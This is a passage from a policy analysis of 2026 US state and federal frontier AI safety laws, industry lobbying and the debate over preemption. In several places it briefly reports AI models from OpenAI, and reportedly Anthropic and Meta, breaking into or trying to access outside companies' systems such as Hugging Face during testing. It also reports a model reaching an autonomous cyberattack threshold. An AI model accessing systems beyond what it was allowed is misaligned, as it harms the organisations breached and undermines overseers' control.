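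There seems to be no published estimate of what the three laws together cost a developer. The best-known estimate of the cost of a state patchwork is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The foundation assumed that all fifty states would pass such laws and counted businesses of every kind, so its figure is of very little use for estimating the cost of laws whose main duties apply to a handful of large AI developers.

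A useful estimate would compare the cost of complying with several state laws with the cost of complying with one national law with the same requirements. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer spends $10 million a year on its framework and model reports, $500,000 on filings and legal advice for each government, and $3 million on an annual audit.

| Laws the developer has to obey | Cost per year |
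|---|---|
| One national law with an audit | $13.5 million |
| Three state laws, one of them with an audit | $14.5 million |
| Fifty state laws that accept the same audit | $38 million |
| Fifty state laws that each require a separate audit | $185 million |

With three laws, the patchwork adds only $1 million, because the developer can use the same framework everywhere. With fifty laws and fifty audits, it adds $171.5 million, more than a third of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The patchwork argument therefore depends less on how many states pass laws than on whether each state accepts compliance work done for the others.

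Penalties can also add up. If a developer published the same false claim about its safety tests in all three states, each could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. A company can avoid this duplication by making accurate claims, and the California and Illinois texts exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Agreement that binds nobody

A supporter of preemption can reply that agreement among three states does not bind the other forty-seven, and that any of the three can change its law next year. Laws requiring companies to tell customers about stolen data also developed state by state. California passed the first in 2002 and every state had one by 2018, but their definitions and deadlines differ. Florida gives companies 30 days to notify customers, while Texas gives them 60. Congress never replaced these laws with a general national one.

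Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute drew the same lesson from earlier digital technologies in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. Londono called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and argued that a federal AI framework should override state law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws already form a patchwork. Crowell & Moring called them "essentially a national framework". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), writing the same month in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, thought Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, had earlier called the differences between California's and New York's laws "minor but meaningful" and put more weight on their similarities. The texts of the laws support that emphasis so far, since New York and Illinois each deliberately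 copied the laws passed before theirs.

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a different objection in testimony to Congress. He expected companies to follow whichever large state had the most aggressive rules, so a few states would in effect set the rules for everyone. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he said in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*.

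Illinois's audit requirement shows how one state could set policy for the others. A developer audited for Illinois will publish a report that people in every state can read, and customers in every state will help pay for it, although only Illinois voters chose the legislators who required it. Opponents can fairly object that this is undemocratic. But if developers everywhere follow the strictest state, they have a single standard, which is what opponents of a patchwork say they want. Opponents who make both complaints have to explain whether they expect too many standards or one that is too strict.

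### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts soon strained the agreement among the states. On 24 July 2026, less than three weeks after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575 million economic development bill that included AI rules (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the AI provisions.

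*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that under the Senate's bill, independent reviewers would assess the catastrophic risks of a leading developer's frontier models at least every 120 days. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI. The bill would also require an annual compliance review similar to the one in Illinois.

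The frequent reviews in Massachusetts would be new because outsiders would judge the model itself, regardless of the developer's own framework. If a framework requires only one easy test of biological weapons risk, an Illinois auditor can report that a developer who ran the test complied. Massachusetts reviewers could run a harder test, find the model dangerous and publish the result.

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill and has called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It argues that states should adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. OpenAI and Google oppose the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarised a report in The Information. That report linked the dispute to growing concern about rogue AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

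On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to Finegold and to the committee negotiating the bill, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill* (2026). Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks legislators fear.

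OpenAI's warning about delay is the stronger of its two objections. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers find the same flaws. But the reviews would follow a fixed schedule, and the state could not use their findings to halt development. Any delay would come mainly from the staff time spent on reviews or from a company's own caution. The complaint about confusion is weaker, because a duty to arrange a review every 120 days is clear, and a developer could meet it while obeying the other three laws. OpenAI's real objection is to the burden, and it would object equally to a federal law with the same schedule.

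Anthropic's position has also changed since 2024, when it did not want the state to influence what went into a developer's framework. Amodei thought then that more detailed rules might make sense in two or three years, so Anthropic's support for outside reviews in 2026 fits his timetable. That support is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's stated dislike of a patchwork, since no other state requires such reviews. Like OpenAI in Illinois, Anthropic may be more willing to praise a common standard when it likes what the standard requires.

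Anthropic has also tried to win support for the rules. It paid for a poll that found broad support among Massachusetts voters for state safety rules, according to *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (MassINC Polling Group, 2026). The pollster planned to release it on 20 July, four days before the Senate acted. A company-sponsored poll deserves the same caution as any other lobbying material. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in the state while legislators considered the rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). That is about a thousandth of what Meta committed to state elections across the country.

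Massachusetts legislators also considered smaller departures from the common text. California and Illinois require a developer to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Under that rule, a developer would not have to tell either state if foreign spies copied the weights and nobody was hurt. *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a Massachusetts House amendment, would have counted the theft itself as an incident. This would have added another difference between state laws, but a useful one, given how much the companies say about keeping America's lead over China.

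On 8 July the House voted 148 to 2 to pass its own economic development bill, which has no frontier AI rules. Six negotiators, three from each chamber, have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, would also have to agree. The bill was still in negotiations in early December. If the two chambers have not passed a final version by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, supporters of the reviews will have to start again with a new bill.

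## OpenAI's 2026 turn to supporting state laws

During the 2025 debate over the moratorium, Chris Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI would "take direction from Congress" on how to reach a national standard (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). By August 2026, OpenAI had largely reversed its approach to the states. It was endorsing state bills without waiting for Congress, and that month it urged Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law.

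### A false start in Illinois

SB 3444, the first Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. The protection would have applied even if someone had used a model to build a nuclear or biological weapon, as long as the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

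The word "recklessly" in SB 3444 would have made it much harder to hold a developer liable. Suppose a developer runs one easy test, fails to notice that its model can help design a pathogen, and thousands of people die. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims could argue that a careful company would have tested the model better, but under SB 3444 they would probably have had to show that the developer knew about the danger and ignored it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills in other states, called the approach "pretty indefensible" in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported another one, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans.

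In April, an OpenAI spokesperson defended SB 3444's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while getting AI to people and businesses. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later said the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. This account is hard to believe because the shield was the bill's central provision, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* pointed out.

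In May OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the bill that became law, and testified for it alongside Anthropic. The bill did not change existing liability, but it added annual audits, which neither California nor New York required. Schweikert reported that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, complained to legislators that the audits broke the principle of three states following the same framework. OpenAI did not raise this objection, although it could have.

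This surprised Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group formerly called Encode Justice. OpenAI had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53, and he accused it of weakening both that law and New York's. He had expected the company to ask Illinois to drop the audits, but he told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that its conduct there looked like "a deliberate reset".

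### How reverse federalism works

Lehane calls the new strategy reverse federalism. He told Politico that OpenAI wanted the big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, proposes that Congress next put the states' common requirements into federal law, give CAISI a larger role, and then preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on subjects such as youth protection and electricity.

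Like OpenAI's earlier requests, the plan therefore ends with a single federal standard that no state can exceed. Under this plan, though, states would write most of the standard first, and companies would have to obey state laws in the meantime.

OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress require:

- tests and safeguards for severe risks
- public safety frameworks and annual outside audits
- incident reports and protection for unreleased model weights
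- whistleblower protections
- penalties for companies that break the rules.

Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would also test the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. If CAISI found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer would have to publish the finding and its response, but could still release the model. This goes further than the voluntary scheme Lehane offered in March 2025. The blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, weeks after OpenAI supported a bill that contained something close to one.

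Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's privacy lobbying, which persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they did not let individuals sue. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so the example supports only the first half of reverse federalism, the spread of similar state laws. If Congress fails to act on AI too, states will remain free to depart from the common text.

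In a July 2026 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane named three core elements for state laws: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He said that going further risked "policy creep" and a patchwork. He also warned states against "mission creep", by which he meant managing major national-security risks or conducting technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

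However, OpenAI had expanded its list of core elements only two months earlier. Illinois had added audits, which small companies opposed as a departure from the standard, and OpenAI put audits on its list after endorsing them. A state that wants to add a new requirement cannot tell in advance whether OpenAI will treat it as an improvement to the standard or an unwelcome expansion of it.

### The requests to California

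On 21 August, two days after its second letter to Massachusetts legislators, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious misbehaviour, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

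In July, OpenAI models gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. SB 53 might not have required developers to report an incident like this, because its loss-of-control rules apply when someone is hurt or killed. OpenAI also wanted developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems or confidential information their models had accessed in this way. That would close a gap in the law, since the victim of a break-in may otherwise learn of it too late to limit the damage.

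If California adopted these changes and New York and Illinois did not, the three laws would differ more, and OpenAI had just warned Massachusetts that such differences cause confusion. Lehane wrote in September that harmonising state laws did not mean freezing them. That is sensible, but Massachusetts could use the same argument to defend its plan for outside reviews every 120 days.

He made that remark on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The post called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning, and endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, SB 1119 would protect young people who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines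 to make it, to follow federal screening standards.

The legislature had already finished work on the bills, so the endorsements could affect only Newsom's decisions. They were still useful, because Lehane considers governors the most important people in state AI policy. Newsom signed two of the four bills, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

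Lofgren and Eshoo argued in 2024 that California should leave biological weapons to federal controls on physical tools. AB 1864 addresses that argument by having federal experts write the screening standard and the state make companies follow it.

SB 813 was a larger concession for OpenAI. Lehane wrote that he would prefer federal rules for technical assessments, which involve highly sensitive information, but that California could help build the system while Congress did nothing. Amodei had used almost the same reasoning about SB 1047 two years earlier, when OpenAI was asking the state not to act.

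### What remains of the 2024 letter

The table compares the main claims in Kwon's letter against SB 1047 with OpenAI's statements from June to September 2026.

| Claim in 2024 | Position in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government should make frontier safety rules | Federal rules are best, but states should act until Congress does | Kept as a goal, dropped as a reason for states to wait |
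| Federal agencies have the necessary security expertise | States should not manage major national-security risks or do highly technical reviews | Kept |
| The AI Safety Institute should have a leading role | Its successor, CAISI, should test the most capable models before release | Kept and strengthened |
| State laws create a patchwork | States should avoid one by copying each other | Kept, with a different remedy |
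| SB 1047 would slow innovation | Strong safeguards support innovation, but inconsistent state laws slow it | Partly dropped |
| SB 1047 would drive talent out of California | Absent from the July and September posts | Dropped without comment |
| Decisions about open-weight models belong to the federal government | Federal safety rules should not become a way to restrict open models | Kept, with more concern for open models |
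| California should not enact SB 1047 | No change announced | Never retracted |

Lehane admitted in September that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills, but he was writing about the four new ones. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although OpenAI had not endorsed that bill before it passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez said the company had lobbied against it.

The July and September posts do not mention China either, although in March 2025 Lehane had called state laws one of China's strategic advantages. In July he still argued that a patchwork would undermine American leadership in AI.

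OpenAI now wants Congress to require several things that SB 1047 contained, including annual audits, protection for model weights and whistleblower rules. In his letter, Kwon objected to who would oversee developers, not to the duties themselves, so OpenAI can ask for them at the federal level without contradicting him. Its support for state laws that impose some of the same duties is harder to reconcile with the letter. The most important SB 1047 provision missing from the blueprint is the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

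### Why OpenAI changed its mind

The failure to win preemption, first through the moratorium and then through the defence bill, best explains why OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane acknowledged this to Politico in May, saying that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI with or without a federal law, so the only question was what kind of rules they would write. He also thought government rules would give the public more confidence in AI at a time of growing opposition to it.

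His September post gives a different reason, the "recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI had announced in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and it had paused some internal work on the model. Rapid progress is a good reason to want mandatory rules soon, but it does not by itself explain why OpenAI began to support state laws, because OpenAI had always treated the danger of advanced models as a reason for federal control. OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315 three months before the Astra announcement.

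The July incident came too late to explain the endorsement in Illinois or the June blueprint. But it closely fits the August request to California, in which OpenAI asked for monitoring and notices that deal with the kind of problem it had just had. The Next Web reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also accessed outside systems during tests, or tried to, so the new duties would have affected OpenAI's competitors too.

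Some critics suspect that OpenAI wants rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. The Next Web observed that a well-funded developer already does everything on OpenAI's September list.

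Monitoring costs would weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If monitoring cost $50 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on monitoring, while one with $25 billion would spend 0.2 per cent. But SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. The competitive disadvantage would therefore mostly affect companies just above the threshold. Kudon warned that more companies will reach $500 million as the industry grows, which is a reason to raise the threshold over time.

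OpenAI also has a competitive motive. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it would benefit if the law imposed the same burdens on Google, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic was in the same position with safety frameworks in 2024. In both cases, the company's interest is a reason to check whether the rule is useful. A duty to tell people that an AI agent has broken into their systems is easy to defend.

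### Leading the Future and Public First Action

While OpenAI's policy staff were supporting state AI laws, its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against them. Forlini reported that Brockman has given it tens of millions of dollars. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz also back the super PAC, which has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor.

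The super PAC has also spent well over $1 million opposing the US House campaign of the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, according to Politico. OpenAI lists that act among the laws it has supported. The money is Brockman's, not the company's, and The Next Web suggested that both positions make sense if the aim is to influence which rules states adopt. The sponsor first passed a stricter bill, so opposing him is compatible with accepting the softened law. But state legislators will probably notice what happened to him, and some may hesitate to sponsor a strong bill whatever OpenAI's lobbyists tell them.

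Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the pro-regulation group Public First Action, so it is directly responsible for the donation, whereas OpenAI can say that Brockman's political spending is personal. Anthropic's donation is also more consistent with its support for state laws than Brockman's spending is with OpenAI's support for them.

Even so, Anthropic and the people behind the group do not agree on everything. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He called the preemption of state laws in a June 2026 federal draft a "generational mistake", while Anthropic has long accepted that a good federal standard could replace state laws. Both donations also give people with a large financial stake in AI more influence over who writes the rules.

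### Federal drafts that would override state laws

Carson was criticising the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years it would also have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use or deploy them, Roll Call reported.

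According to Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Their main requirements would have become federal law, which state attorneys general could still have enforced, but the states could not have made the requirements stricter during the three years. The draft would probably have stopped California from adopting OpenAI's August proposal, since its duty to monitor models during training would regulate their development. OpenAI had called the work on the draft "a productive step forward" in July.

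Courts would also have had to decide where development ends and deployment begins. A state law against releasing any model that fails a biological weapons test regulates deployment, but to comply, the developer would have to test the model before release and might have to retrain it.

The bipartisan bill was a much better offer to the states than the 2025 moratorium, because its preemption was shorter and came with federal rules. It still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make the bill do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

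On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the central part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Lehane endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed such a requirement in a federal bill. But the company had already asked for federal audits in its blueprint.

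Meanwhile, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was working with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a stronger bill that would also have overridden state AI laws. The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan reported that the negotiators had not decided who would run the safety tests.

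That draft would have given the companies the preemption they wanted, but in exchange for stricter requirements than OpenAI had proposed. The blueprint left the final decision on release to the developer. Lehane said in July that OpenAI had held constructive talks with Senate leaders, and wrote in September that it would support serious bills even if it would have designed them differently. He did not say whether OpenAI would support a bill that included a power to block models.

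Neither chamber moved quickly. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The December proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

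Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

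If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer would have to satisfy both the new federal regulator and any stricter state law. California could keep SB 53 and add the monitoring duty that OpenAI requested. Federal experts would test the models, which would answer the complaint that states lack federal expertise, but companies would still not have a single national standard. All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

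OpenAI has supported the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but the December versions of the bill include a power to block models and leave out preemption, both important conflicts with the company's blueprint.

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In October, Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive.

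Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much stricter measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals go well beyond the transparency standard he had asked for in 2025, and the evaluators and blocking power resemble parts of the December bills. Amodei's proposals also go further than OpenAI's blueprint, although Lehane has said that governments should set common rules for when development must slow or stop. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

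Meta's position on the three bills is unclear. It has clearly accepted only one national arrangement, the voluntary White House accord that Zuckerberg signed in September, which does not override any state law.
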